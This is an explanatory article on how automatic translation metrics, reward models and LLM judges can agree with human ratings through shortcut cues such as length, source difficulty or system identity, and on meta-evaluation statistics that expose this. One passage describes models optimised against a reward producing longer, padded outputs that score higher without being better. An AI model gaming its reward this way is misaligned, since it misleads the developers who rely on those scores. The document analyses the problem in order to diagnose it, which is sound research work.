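# Shortcut cues that let automatic evaluators score well without judging quality

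## How automatic evaluators are tested, and what counts as a shortcut

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores text in place of a human reader. Developers of translation systems and chatbots use these programs because human judgement is slow and expensive. The scores help them decide which version of a system to release, which answers to keep as training data and which behaviour to reinforce.

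Researchers usually test automatic evaluators by comparing their scores with human or otherwise verified judgements of the same texts, a process called meta-evaluation. High agreement can mean that an evaluator recognises good text, but it can also arise because the evaluator responds to something that tends to accompany good text, such as its length or the system that wrote it.

### Three kinds of evaluator

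A translation metric gives a translation a numerical score, usually based on the source text, a human reference translation, or both. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with the reference. Newer ones such as COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings. Researchers use metrics to compare translation systems and, increasingly, to tune them. The main testing ground for metrics is the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 evaluators across 16 language pairs.

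A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which should be higher for better responses. According to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), reward models are mainly used to provide the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to filter training data, and to pick one of several answers written by a language model (best-of-N sampling).

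An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. It takes a prompt and one or two responses and gives a score or a verdict, often with reasons. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, attribute the popularity of LLM judges to the cost of human evaluation and to older metrics' weak correlation with human opinion on complex or creative tasks. The three kinds of evaluator overlap. For example, the WMT25 organisers also prompted twelve ordinary language models to grade translations.

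### The judgements an evaluator has to match

The most detailed standard for human evaluation of translation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version that WMT adopted. Professional translators read each segment (a sentence or short passage) in the context of its document, highlight every error, up to five, and label each with a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the segment's penalty, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points. The segment's score is its total penalty averaged over the translators, from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

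MQM is expensive, and WMT25 used a lighter protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for 14 of its 16 language pairs. In ESA, annotators mark errors and their severity without categorising them, then set a score from 0 to 100 on a slider. In the main evaluation task at WMT26 (2026), automatic evaluators also list errors, and the organisers convert each list into a score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one.

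Automatic evaluators for chatbots are usually tested against preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

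Reward models learn from many thousands of such pairs, generally through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the labels. Liu and colleagues note that when the reward is a weighted sum of text features, this amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses. Any feature that differs consistently between preferred and rejected responses can therefore receive a weight. In the South African example, the preferred answer is correct, but it is also longer, more cautious and written by a stronger model, and the label doesn't show which of these mattered.

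### Measuring agreement

Suppose five systems translate the same segment. The table gives invented human scores out of 100, the scores of an invented metric, and the number of words in each translation.

| Translation | Human score | Metric score | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 88 | 21 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 18 |
| D | 60 | 72 | 15 |
| E | 50 | 60 | 11 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With *h* for a human score, *m* for a metric score and a bar for the average, it is

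r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 660 / √(1000 × 528), or 0.91. Pairwise accuracy depends only on order. Five translations make ten pairs, and the metric orders eight of them the same way as the human scores, reversing only A–B and C–D, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.80.

The two statistics can diverge. If translation E were very bad, with a human score of 0 and a metric score of 10, the correlation would rise to 0.98 while the pairwise accuracy stayed at 0.80. One extreme case can dominate a correlation, as Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) warn in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. Pairwise accuracy has the opposite weakness, since misordering two nearly equal translations counts as much as misordering a good one and a terrible one.

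The same statistics apply at two levels. Segment-level meta-evaluation tests whether the evaluator scores individual translations as people do. System-level meta-evaluation averages each system's scores over the whole test set, then tests whether the evaluator ranks the systems correctly. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the other. At WMT25, on the language pairs with references, GPT-4.1 as a judge had the highest system-level agreement, 0.849, but its segment-level agreement was only 0.489, lower than the 0.554 of chrF, which simply matches characters.

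The usual statistic for reward models and for judges that choose between responses is accuracy, or how often the evaluator picks the response with the better label. Random guessing scores 50% with two responses. Malik and colleagues use four for most of their benchmark, which lowers that to 25% and leaves more room between the scores of a strong evaluator and a useless one.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

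The word count in the last column of the table can also be treated as a metric. It correlates with the human scores at 0.93 and orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, so it beats the actual metric on both statistics. It does well because the poor translations in this small set mainly fail by leaving things out. But word count doesn't measure whether a translation is accurate, so a sixth system that wrote 22 words of fluent nonsense would rank first.

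A shortcut cue is a feature, such as word count, that predicts the reference judgements in a test set but isn't what the evaluator should assess. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) defines a spurious correlate as an attribute that correlates with human judgement on the evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test distribution. Under the paper's definition, an evaluator depends on the attribute if, on that second distribution, the evaluator's scores still correlate with the attribute but no longer with human judgement. In the paper's example, half the chatbot replies in a test set are by professional writers and half are ungrammatical gibberish, so a grammar checker would score very well.

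Under this definition, a feature becomes a shortcut because of the composition of the test set. The definition also separates shortcuts from biases in general. If an evaluator favours something unrelated to the labels, its agreement with them falls, and an ordinary meta-evaluation will show the drop. A shortcut can go unnoticed because it raises agreement.

How an evaluator should treat a cue depends on how closely the cue is related to quality.

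**Position in the prompt** has no bearing on a response's quality, so any weight a judge gives to position is an error. Silva and colleagues count position among the recurring biases of LLM judges and describe judging each pair twice, with the order swapped, as a common remedy. Position becomes a shortcut only if the test set puts the better response in one place more often than the other, and random ordering prevents that. System identity is a harder case because strong systems write better sentences on average, and shuffling cannot remove that connection, even though coming from a strong system does not make a given sentence better.

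**Fluency** is one part of quality. Readers want natural, grammatical text, and MQM deducts points when a translation lacks it, but a fluent translation can still have the wrong meaning. In the English-to-German figures that Freitag and colleagues published, fluency errors made up about 24% to 30% of the total penalty for each of the seven machine systems. Yet ranking all ten entrants, including the human translators, by fluency penalty alone puts 43 of the 45 pairs in the same order as the full MQM score. Systems that made fewer fluency errors tended to make fewer accuracy errors too, so a system-level test on this data could hardly distinguish a complete evaluator from one that ignored meaning.

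Length is sometimes a cause of quality. When a user wants a detailed explanation, the extra sentences may be what makes one answer better, and a translation that omits a clause is both shorter and worse. But padding makes an answer longer without improving it, so an evaluator would make mistakes if it either ignored length altogether or always rewarded it. A correlation between scores and length is therefore not in itself evidence of a fault, whereas a dependence on position always is.

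### Why a cue can work on the test and fail in use

The accuracy of an evaluator that relies on a cue depends on how strongly the cue correlates with quality in the data being scored. For example, suppose an evaluator's score is 0.3 times quality plus 0.7 times some cue, with both standardized. If the cue and quality correlate at 0.8 in the test set, the score correlates with quality at 0.90, and the evaluator looks excellent. On new data where the cue and quality are unrelated, the score's correlation with quality is only 0.39.

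Durmus and colleagues found something similar in the evaluation of summaries for faithfulness, meaning whether a summary sticks to what its article says. The cue was density, the average length of the passages a summary copies from the article. Copying is a safe way to be faithful, and across all pairs drawn from 16 summarisation systems, density alone identified the more faithful system 81% of the time, about as often as DAE, a metric trained for the purpose (80%). Among systems that were faithful without much copying, as the best systems of the day were, density's accuracy fell to 40% and DAE's to 38%. Systems of similar quality are harder to rank, which would explain a fall towards 50% but not below it. DAE's scores also correlated twice as strongly with density (0.76) as with human judgement (0.38).

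In that case the systems had changed independently of the evaluator. When developers use an evaluator to select or train a model, they cause the change themselves. Best-of-N sampling keeps whichever answer scores highest, and if extra length raises the score as reliably as extra insight, length is much easier to produce. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many thousands of times and updates the model accordingly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting the reward into a true and a spurious component, and includes an example in which optimising the reward lowers the real rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training. Liu and colleagues explain that the standard precaution is a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, which limits how far it can move into regions where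 the reward model is wrong.

Machine translation provides direct evidence that selecting outputs with a metric inflates scores. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) studied systems that generate many candidate translations and keep the one a chosen metric scores highest. Compared with human ratings, that metric overestimated the quality of the selected translations. So did other neural metrics not used in the selection, which suggests that neural metrics make some of the same mistakes and that a second one is a poor check on the first. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level analysis without the translation systems likely to have been tuned on metrics. Agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22, a likely target for such tuning, but changed little for chrF, an unlikely target (0.789 to 0.786). Neither study identifies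 the cue responsible.

An evaluator can also do well on tests and poorly in use for reasons other than a shortcut. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF can go badly with a high-scoring reward model simply because the reward model comes from a different family of language models than the model being trained.

### The precedent: inference without the premise

Natural language inference provides a well-known precedent for suspecting that a good score might not require doing the task. In this task, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Two groups removed the premise, which should make the task impossible. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, then one of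 the standard datasets, it was right 67% of the time, against 34% for always giving the most common answer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, obtained a similar result and found that this approach beat always giving the most common answer on six of ten datasets.

The clues came from the way people had written the data. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to quickly invent one hypothesis of each type. For a contradiction, many used a negation, so words like "nobody" and "never" became clues to the answer. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. For a hypothesis that followed from the premise, they often just cut words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models on the examples that their classifier, which saw only the hypothesis, got wrong.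 The best model scored 72.7% on these examples, down from 86.5% on the full test. This was still far above chance, so the models had learned something besides the clues, but less than the full-test score suggested.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Dataset builders now routinely test for this problem. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, models that were not shown the premise scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Researchers have also applied this method to evaluators. The WMT25 baselines included two "sentinel" metrics designed to lack information they would need to judge a translation.

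## How agreement statistics reward knowing the item or the system

A sentinel metric lacks information it needs to judge translation quality, but it can still agree with human judges to some extent because some source segments are harder to translate than others and some systems translate better than others. An evaluator that picks up either pattern can partly predict human scores without checking whether a translation is correct. Its measured agreement with human judges depends on which scores the meta-evaluation compares with each other.

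### The three parts of a human score

In a WMT test set, each system usually translates every segment, so the human scores form a grid with a row for each system and a column for each segment. The score of system *i* on segment *j* is a sum:

hᵢⱼ = μ + aⱼ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The segment effect aⱼ is the difference between μ and the average score on segment *j*, and the system effect bᵢ is the difference between μ and the average score of system *i*. The remainder eᵢⱼ covers everything else, such as a system translating one segment unusually well or badly, and disagreement among annotators, which can be large. In *Hy-MT3*, a report on Tencent's translation models, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten annotators score the same translations from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average.

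Suppose the segment effects have a variance of 4, the system effects 1 and the remainders 5, to use invented numbers. The three parts are uncorrelated, so the human scores have a total variance of 10.

Suppose an evaluator's score for each translation is just the segment effect. It gives all translations of a sentence the same score, high for easy sentences and low for hard ones. Its covariance with the human scores is 4, its standard deviation is 2, and the standard deviation of the human scores is √10, so the correlation is 4 / (2 × √10), or 0.63. If the evaluator's score is the system effect instead, the correlation is 1 / (1 × √10), or 0.32.

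Both figures are for *no grouping*, in which researchers pool every score in the grid and calculate one correlation. Under *system grouping*, they calculate a separate correlation over each system's translations and average the results. Under *segment grouping*, each correlation covers only the translations of one segment, and the average is over segments. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call the three schemes No Grouping, Group by System and Group by Item. The choice makes a large difference in the example:

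| Evaluator's score | No grouping | System grouping | Segment grouping | Ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment effect only | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0 | All tied |
| System effect only | 0.32 | 0 | 0.41 | Perfect |
| Segment effect + system effect | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.41 | Perfect |
| Human score + random error (variance 10) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.61 | Almost perfect |

System grouping slightly helps the segment-only evaluator. Differences between systems, which it cannot predict, drop out of the human scores and leave a variance of 9. Segment grouping leaves it with nothing, because all its scores within a segment are the same. (A correlation with a constant is undefined, and the table counts it as 0.)

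Grouping by segment helps the system-only evaluator, because comparing translations of the same segment removes the segment effects. The remaining variance is 6, so the evaluator's correlation rises from 0.32 to 1/√6, or 0.41. If all the parts follow normal distributions, it puts 63% of same-segment pairs in the right order. At system level it is perfect, since a system's average over the whole test set is μ + bᵢ.

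With no grouping, an evaluator that combines the two effects gets 0.71, the same as one that follows the human scores with some random error. With segment grouping, the first gets 0.41 and the second gets 0.61. Segment grouping also changes how real metrics rank. But it removes only the advantage of using segment difficulty, and an evaluator can still raise its score by using differences in system quality.

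A gap between system-level and segment-level results does not prove that an evaluator uses this shortcut. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 led at system level but trailed chrF at segment level. Reliance on differences between systems could produce that result, but so could random error, because it averages out over a test set.

### Subtracting both averages

Researchers can remove both advantages by subtracting each system's average and each segment's average from the human scores and adding back the overall average, then doing the same to the evaluator's scores. This leaves only the remainders. In the example, the evaluators built from segment effects, system effects or both now score 0, and the one with random error scores 5 / √(5 × 15), or 0.58.

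Gao and colleagues arrive at a similar calculation while trying to estimate how much better one translation system is than another, using a few human ratings and many automatic scores. They take the average difference between the two systems' automatic scores on segments without human ratings, multiply it by a weight, and add a correction calculated from the segments with human ratings. The more strongly the human and automatic differences correlate, the fewer human ratings they need.

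For a given pair of systems, the saving is roughly the squared correlation, across segments, between the human and automatic score differences. Gao and colleagues average this over all pairs and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means the same precision requires about 40% fewer human-rated segments.

This ratio does not reward either shortcut. Subtracting the scores of two translations of the same segment cancels the segment effect. The difference between the two system effects is the same on every segment, so it cannot contribute to a correlation across segments. In the example, an evaluator that knew only the system would not reduce the number of human ratings needed, while the evaluator with random error would reduce it by a third.

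However, subtracting the system averages also discards the differences that metrics are mainly meant to measure. An evaluator could add ten points to every translation by one system, and so ruin the ranking, without changing its correlation with the remainders. Gao and colleagues can ignore such a bias because the human ratings correct it, but it is a serious problem for a developer who ranks systems with a metric alone.

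Segment averages can be useful too. WMT26 had a task in which evaluators decide whether a translation is free of errors and can be released without human review. Evaluators that decide by numerical score apply one threshold to translations of many sources, so their scores must be comparable across sources. A test on remainders alone would not show whether they are.

Even the remainders are partly predictable without reading the translations, because a system may be better at one type of text than another. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) reports MQM penalties for English-to-German systems on several types of text. On news, ONLINE-W had an average penalty of 2.69, better than GPT-4's 4.00, but on user reviews it had 7.13, worse than GPT-4's 4.60. An evaluator given only the system and the type of text could predict some of this variation, and subtracting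 the two sets of averages would not remove it.

### How a few very bad systems inflate a correlation

Each language pair at WMT typically has only 10 to 15 systems. If one of them is far worse than the rest, an evaluator can get a high system-level Pearson correlation just by giving that system a low score. Suppose nine systems have metric scores uncorrelated with their human scores. Adding a tenth that lies six standard deviations below the average of the others on both raises the correlation from 0 to 0.78, but raises pairwise accuracy only from 50% to 60%.

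Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this effect in data from WMT's 2019 metrics task. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were much worse than the others. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with its source, correlated with the human scores at 0.92 across all 22 systems and at −0.01 without those two. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. For English to Kazakh, removing two of eleven systems lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58.

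To identify outliers, Mathur and colleagues avoid the mean and the standard deviation, since a very bad system distorts both. They use the median absolute deviation of the human scores *s*:

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

The outlier rule removes any system whose human score lies more than 2.5 median absolute deviations from the median. It does not consider the metric's scores, because a system with an unusual combination of human and metric scores may be one that the metric has misjudged, and removing it would hide the mistake.

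The rule can still hide metrics' mistakes. In Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics rated the outlier too highly, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97 and YiSi-2's from −0.57 to 0.82. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting the correlation without outliers on its own.

Testing metrics on only the best few systems is not enough either, because four systems of similar quality are too few for a meaningful correlation. In earlier WMT results, correlations often fell when the organisers kept only the top four systems, which had suggested that metrics become unreliable among strong systems. Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for every run of four neighbouring systems and found that they varied widely at all levels of quality. In German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth but had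 a correlation of −1 on the top four.

The worst system is the easiest for an evaluator to identify correctly, but developers usually want to compare systems that are close in quality.

### A baseline that reads only the system's name

The 2023 WMT metrics task included a baseline called Random-sysname, whose only input is the name of the translation system. It hashes the name to an arbitrary but repeatable digit from 0 to 9, then draws each segment's score from a normal distribution centred on that digit, with a standard deviation of 2. Some systems therefore get consistently higher scores on average than others, but the order is arbitrary. Unlike the system-only evaluator in the example, Random-sysname has no information about which systems are good.

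Freitag and colleagues scored every metric on ten tasks. One was pairwise accuracy in ranking systems, over all three language pairs together, and it had a weight of 3. The other nine had a weight of 1 each, with three for each language pair:

- the system-level Pearson correlation
- the segment-level Pearson correlation, with no grouping
- the segment-level pairwise accuracy, with segment grouping.

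The organisers rescaled correlations from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 to put them on the same scale as accuracies, so a correlation of zero counts as 0.5.

On this scale Random-sysname got 0.529 overall and averaged 0.463 on the six segment-level tasks, where its average is close to what a metric with no information would get. Neither figure means that it was right about half the time. Chance is 0.5 for the converted correlations and for the accuracy in ranking systems, but for segment-level accuracy it depends on how often human scores are tied. Metrics get credit there for predicting that two translations are tied, and the organisers set the threshold for a tie at whatever value suits each metric best. If human scores are tied for a share *t* of the pairs, a metric with no information can expect *t* by calling every pair a tie, or (1 − *t*)/2 by never doing so. The better of these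 is at least a third but can be well below a half. Random-sysname got between 0.381 and 0.428 on the three tasks that use segment-level accuracy, and its segment-level correlations were only 0.018 to 0.064 before conversion.

The overall score of 0.529 is partly due to luck, because the hash function happened to give better systems slightly higher digits. This produced system-level correlations of 0.357, 0.209 and 0.093. With about a dozen systems, random scores produce correlations with a standard deviation of around 0.3, so these values are unremarkable.

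One real metric, prismSrc, did worse overall than Random-sysname, scoring 0.455. It uses a multilingual translation model to estimate a translation's probability given its source. PrismSrc beat Random-sysname on the segment-level tasks, with an average of 0.530, but tended to rank systems in the wrong order, with system-level correlations of −0.327, −0.017 and −0.406. For English to German, its segment-level correlation with no grouping was 0.425, almost equal to the 0.432 of COMET, a much stronger metric overall. Its accuracy with segment grouping was 0.426, barely above Random-sysname's 0.409. The segment-only evaluator in the example has the same strengths and weaknesses, which suggests that much of prismSrc's agreement came from differences between segments.

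Random-sysname's digits are arbitrary, so it shows little about how much knowing the system can help a metric. A metric that gave every translation its system's average human score would get 1 on all the system-level tasks, which make up half the total weight. Even if it only matched Random-sysname on the other tasks, its overall score would be (1 + 0.463)/2, or 0.73. BLEU (0.696) and chrF (0.694) score lower, even though they compare the translation with a reference. No metric has those averages in advance, but a rough idea of which systems are strong would provide part of the benefit.

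### Metrics that treat systems unequally

A metric can also go wrong by being more generous to some systems than to others. von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, test whether a given metric score corresponds to the same human score whichever system wrote the translation. For XCOMET, the winning metric at WMT23, it did not. In Chinese to English, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the system that people rated best, Lan-BridgeMT, and −10.2 for the one they rated worst, NLLB-Greedy. (The human scores are MQM penalties with a minus sign, so 0 is perfect.)

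To measure the effect, von Däniken and colleagues fit a curve, f_G, that converts metric scores into expected human scores, using data from all the systems together. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls when the metric score rises. They then fit a separate curve, f_k, for each system *k*. The expected deviation is the difference between the two curves, averaged over the system's *N* translations, with metric scores *m*:

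ED(k) = (1/N) Σ f_G(m) − (1/N) Σ f_k(m)

The second term corresponds to the system's average human score, so a positive deviation means that the metric overrates the system. System dependence is the gap between the most overrated and the most underrated system:

SysDep = max ED(k) − min ED(k)

Three of the 15 Chinese-to-English systems illustrate the result for XCOMET:

| System | Human average (rank) | Average expected from XCOMET | Expected deviation | Rank by XCOMET |
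|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.100 (1st) | −2.920 | −0.820 | 2nd |
| ONLINE-M | −5.433 (12th) | −4.907 | 0.526 | 15th |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.574 (15th) | −4.578 | 1.996 | 12th |

The deviations of the 15 systems range from −0.820 to 1.996, which gives a SysDep of 2.816. NLLB-Greedy gains three places and moves ahead of ONLINE-M, which people rated more than a point better.

Random error can produce a high SysDep, so a high value does not by itself show that a metric favours some systems. The earlier evaluator, whose score is the human score plus random error, is an example. Half the variance of its scores is error, so the best prediction of a human score lies halfway between the evaluator's score and the overall average. If a system is really 2 points better than average, the shared curve puts it only 1 point above average, and its expected deviation is −1. A system 2 points worse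 than average gets a deviation of +1. Yet this evaluator scores all systems the same way and ranks them almost perfectly.

XCOMET's deviations partly fit this pattern: they are most negative for the two best systems and most positive for the three worst. Random-sysname is the extreme case. A metric with no information predicts about the same average for every system, so its SysDep is roughly the gap between the best and worst human averages. For Chinese to English, that gap is 4.47, and Random-sysname's SysDep is 4.53.

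von Däniken and colleagues did check whether the variation could be due to chance. They repeatedly split a single system's translations into random halves and treated the halves as different systems. For XCOMET in Chinese to English, the largest SysDep they obtained was 0.68, far below 2.82. This rules out an accident of sampling. But two halves of one system have almost the same average quality, so the check can't rule out the pull towards the average that random error causes.

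The rankings are better evidence of unequal treatment. Random error pulls all systems' scores towards the average but, over more than a thousand segments, should not put the worst system above one that is a full point better. The English-to-German results also suggest unequal treatment. People rated the AIRC system the worst by a wide margin, so random error alone should have made it the most overrated. XCOMET overrated it by 0.57, but overrated two versions of the NLLB model by 1.14 and 1.79.

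This still doesn't show that XCOMET recognises NLLB's translations. NLLB may often make a type of mistake that XCOMET fails to penalise, in which case XCOMET would also overrate any other system's translations that contain it. The same ambiguity arises when LLM judges prefer their own answers. Resolving it requires experiments that separate the writer's identity from the text's quality.

### System names in the WMT26 test data

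According to Zheng and colleagues, the official segment-level measure at WMT26 was a "screen-based" version of Pairwise Difference Pearson, a statistic that DiIanni and Deutsch proposed in 2025. It takes the differences in human scores between translations of the same segment and correlates them with the differences in automatic scores, which cancels the segment effects. Differences between systems remain, so the system-only evaluator in the example would again get 0.41. The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, gives partial credit according to how certain each ranking is. It would give full credit for correct system averages.

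Participants may have had information about which system produced each translation. In the test file format that WMT (2026) published, each translation appears under a key such as "systemName1", but the organisers did not say on the task page whether the keys in the actual file were real names or codes. The human ratings they released later identify at least some systems by name. *In the Blind* (2026), which describes how a team built reference translations for WMT26, reports that the team's references appear in those ratings as a system called "PseudoRef".

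Codes would only partly solve the problem, because a consistent code still shows which translations come from the same system. An evaluator could average its scores for each code and then move each score towards that average. In the example, this could raise the correlation under segment grouping from 0.61 to 0.67 for the evaluator with random error, without any new information about the individual translations.

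The baselines that WMT planned for 2026 were established metrics and general-purpose language models, and none used only system identity, as Random-sysname does. Zheng and colleagues reproduce ten results from the organisers' October 2026 findings, and none of those is an identity baseline either. The best official entry among the ten, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a segment-level score of 0.736, and chrF had 0.601. Without an identity baseline, these scores don't show how much of the agreement an evaluator could have obtained from system averages alone.

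## Translation metrics denied the source or the translation

Random-sysname shows how a metric scores with no information about quality. A more demanding baseline has some information, but too little to judge quality properly. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti et al., 2024) introduces three such baselines, called sentinel metrics. Each is a neural metric trained on human ratings in the usual way, but it receives only one of the three texts that metrics normally use.

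The candidate-only sentinel receives only the translation it scores, called the candidate. It can detect clumsy or ungrammatical wording but cannot check whether the meaning is right. The source-only sentinel receives only the source text, and the reference-only sentinel receives only the human reference translation. Because neither of these two receives the translation it scores, they can only learn which kinds of text tend to get good or bad translations.

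All three sentinels use XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual language model that also underlies COMET-22. The model turns the text into a vector, and a small network on top turns the vector into a score. Perrella and colleagues trained each sentinel to minimise the squared difference between its scores and human scores. They made one pass over WMT ratings from 2017 to 2020, which use a 0-to-100 scale, and then one pass over MQM scores. The training data stop at 2022, so they don't include the WMT23 test set.

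### The sentinels at WMT23

On the six segment-level tasks of WMT23, the candidate-only sentinel averaged 0.626 and came tenth of 33 metrics. COMET and BLEURT-20, two established neural metrics that compare a translation with a reference, both averaged 0.622.

The sentinel's lead over COMET comes entirely from the three tasks that used Pearson correlation with no grouping. Its average correlation on those tasks was 0.493, against 0.410 for COMET, before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale. On the three accuracy tasks, which compare only translations of the same segment, COMET led 0.540 to 0.506. If the organisers had used segment grouping for the correlations as well, COMET would have averaged 0.628 and the sentinel 0.561, which is between BLEU (0.554) and chrF (0.570).

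The effect of grouping is clearest in the Chinese-to-English results. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores. Each rank covers a cluster of metrics that a significance test cannot separate.

| Metric | No grouping | System grouping | Segment grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1st) | 0.610 (1st) | 0.421 (2nd) |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.580 (3rd) | 0.578 (2nd) | 0.201 (11th) |
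| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4th) | 0.561 (3rd) | 0 (14th) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 (5th) | 0.525 (4th) | 0 (14th) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7th) | 0.378 (9th) | 0.434 (1st) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9th) | 0.345 (12th) | 0.364 (4th) |
| BLEU | 0.119 (19th) | 0.093 (20th) | 0.208 (11th) |

The source-only sentinel came fourth with no grouping. Its correlation of 0.540 means the Chinese text alone predicted 29% of the variance in the human scores. As with the invented segment-only evaluator, system grouping helped it slightly, and segment grouping put it in the last cluster with Random-sysname.

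GEMBA-MQM moved the other way, from seventh to first. It prompts GPT-4 to list a translation's errors and was not trained on human ratings. Perrella and colleagues suggest that it therefore could not learn which sources usually get low scores. A metric trained on ratings can learn this from any feature that marks a hard source. They give the example of a metric that deducts points for named entities. If sentences full of names are harder to translate, the deduction improves the metric's agreement with human raters across different sources. It doesn't help compare translations of the same source, because those should all contain the same names.

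The candidate-only sentinel lost most but not all of its agreement under segment grouping. In English to German, where the segments were whole paragraphs, its correlation was still 0.396, higher than those of chrF (0.336) and BLEU (0.310), which both use a reference. In Hebrew to English, its correlation was only 0.104.

### Whether real metrics use the same clues

XCOMET-Ensemble had the best results in the table with no grouping, but its scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). The correlation with the sentinel was 0.315 for GEMBA-MQM and 0.071 for BLEU. Perrella and colleagues argue that leading metrics may have learned the same cues as the sentinel. They caution that XCOMET and the sentinels are similar neural networks trained for the same objective on largely the same data, which alone would make their scores alike.

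Caution is also needed because even a perfect metric would correlate with the source-only sentinel, since translations of hard sources really are worse. Human scores correlate with the sentinel at 0.540, and random disagreement among annotators lowers that figure. If such disagreement made up 48% of the variance in the human scores, a perfect metric would reach 0.750 too. XCOMET-Ensemble does use more than source difficulty. Its scores still correlate with human scores at 0.44 after removing what the source-only sentinel predicts from both, close to the 0.421 under segment grouping.

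In Chinese-to-English translation, XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although annotators rated many of these perfect or nearly so. Most other metrics trained to predict a human score had a similar ceiling. But GEMBA-MQM gave top marks to several translations of more than 1,200 characters, and so did MaTESe, which learned from human annotations to mark errors instead of predicting a score.

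Training on squared error favours metrics that give long translations lower scores. When the input doesn't show whether a translation is right, a metric minimises its expected error by predicting the average human score for similar texts, and long texts have lower averages because they offer more room for mistakes. This bias does little harm when a developer compares translations of one source, since they have similar lengths. It matters more when a developer uses a single score threshold to choose which translations to release, because good long translations will fall below it.

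### Credit for ties

Segment grouping stops metrics from benefiting from differences in source difficulty, but the accuracy statistic WMT used within segments had another weakness, involving ties. Ties are common in MQM because every flawless translation scores 0. At WMT23, human raters gave the same score to 23% of same-segment pairs in English to German, 24% in Chinese to English and 43% in Hebrew to English.

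The statistic, acc_eq, divides pairs of translations into five groups. *C* is the number that the metric and the human scores put in the same order, and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. *Tₕ* pairs are tied only in the human scores, *Tₘ* only in the metric's, and *Tₕₘ* in both. Then

acc_eq = (C + Tₕₘ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

Perrella and colleagues give an example of four translations with metric scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 and human scores of 5, 3, 5 and 5. Of the six pairs, the metric orders one correctly and reverses two. Two more are tied only in the human scores and one is tied in both, so acc_eq is 2/6, or 0.33.

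Most neural metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so WMT sets a threshold, ε, for each metric and counts two scores as tied if they differ by no more than ε. This step, called tie calibration, picks the ε that gives the metric its highest acc_eq on the test set itself. In the example, the best ε is 0.2, which makes all six pairs ties, just as if the metric had given every translation the same score. Its acc_eq still rises to 0.5, because three of the six pairs are tied in the human scores.

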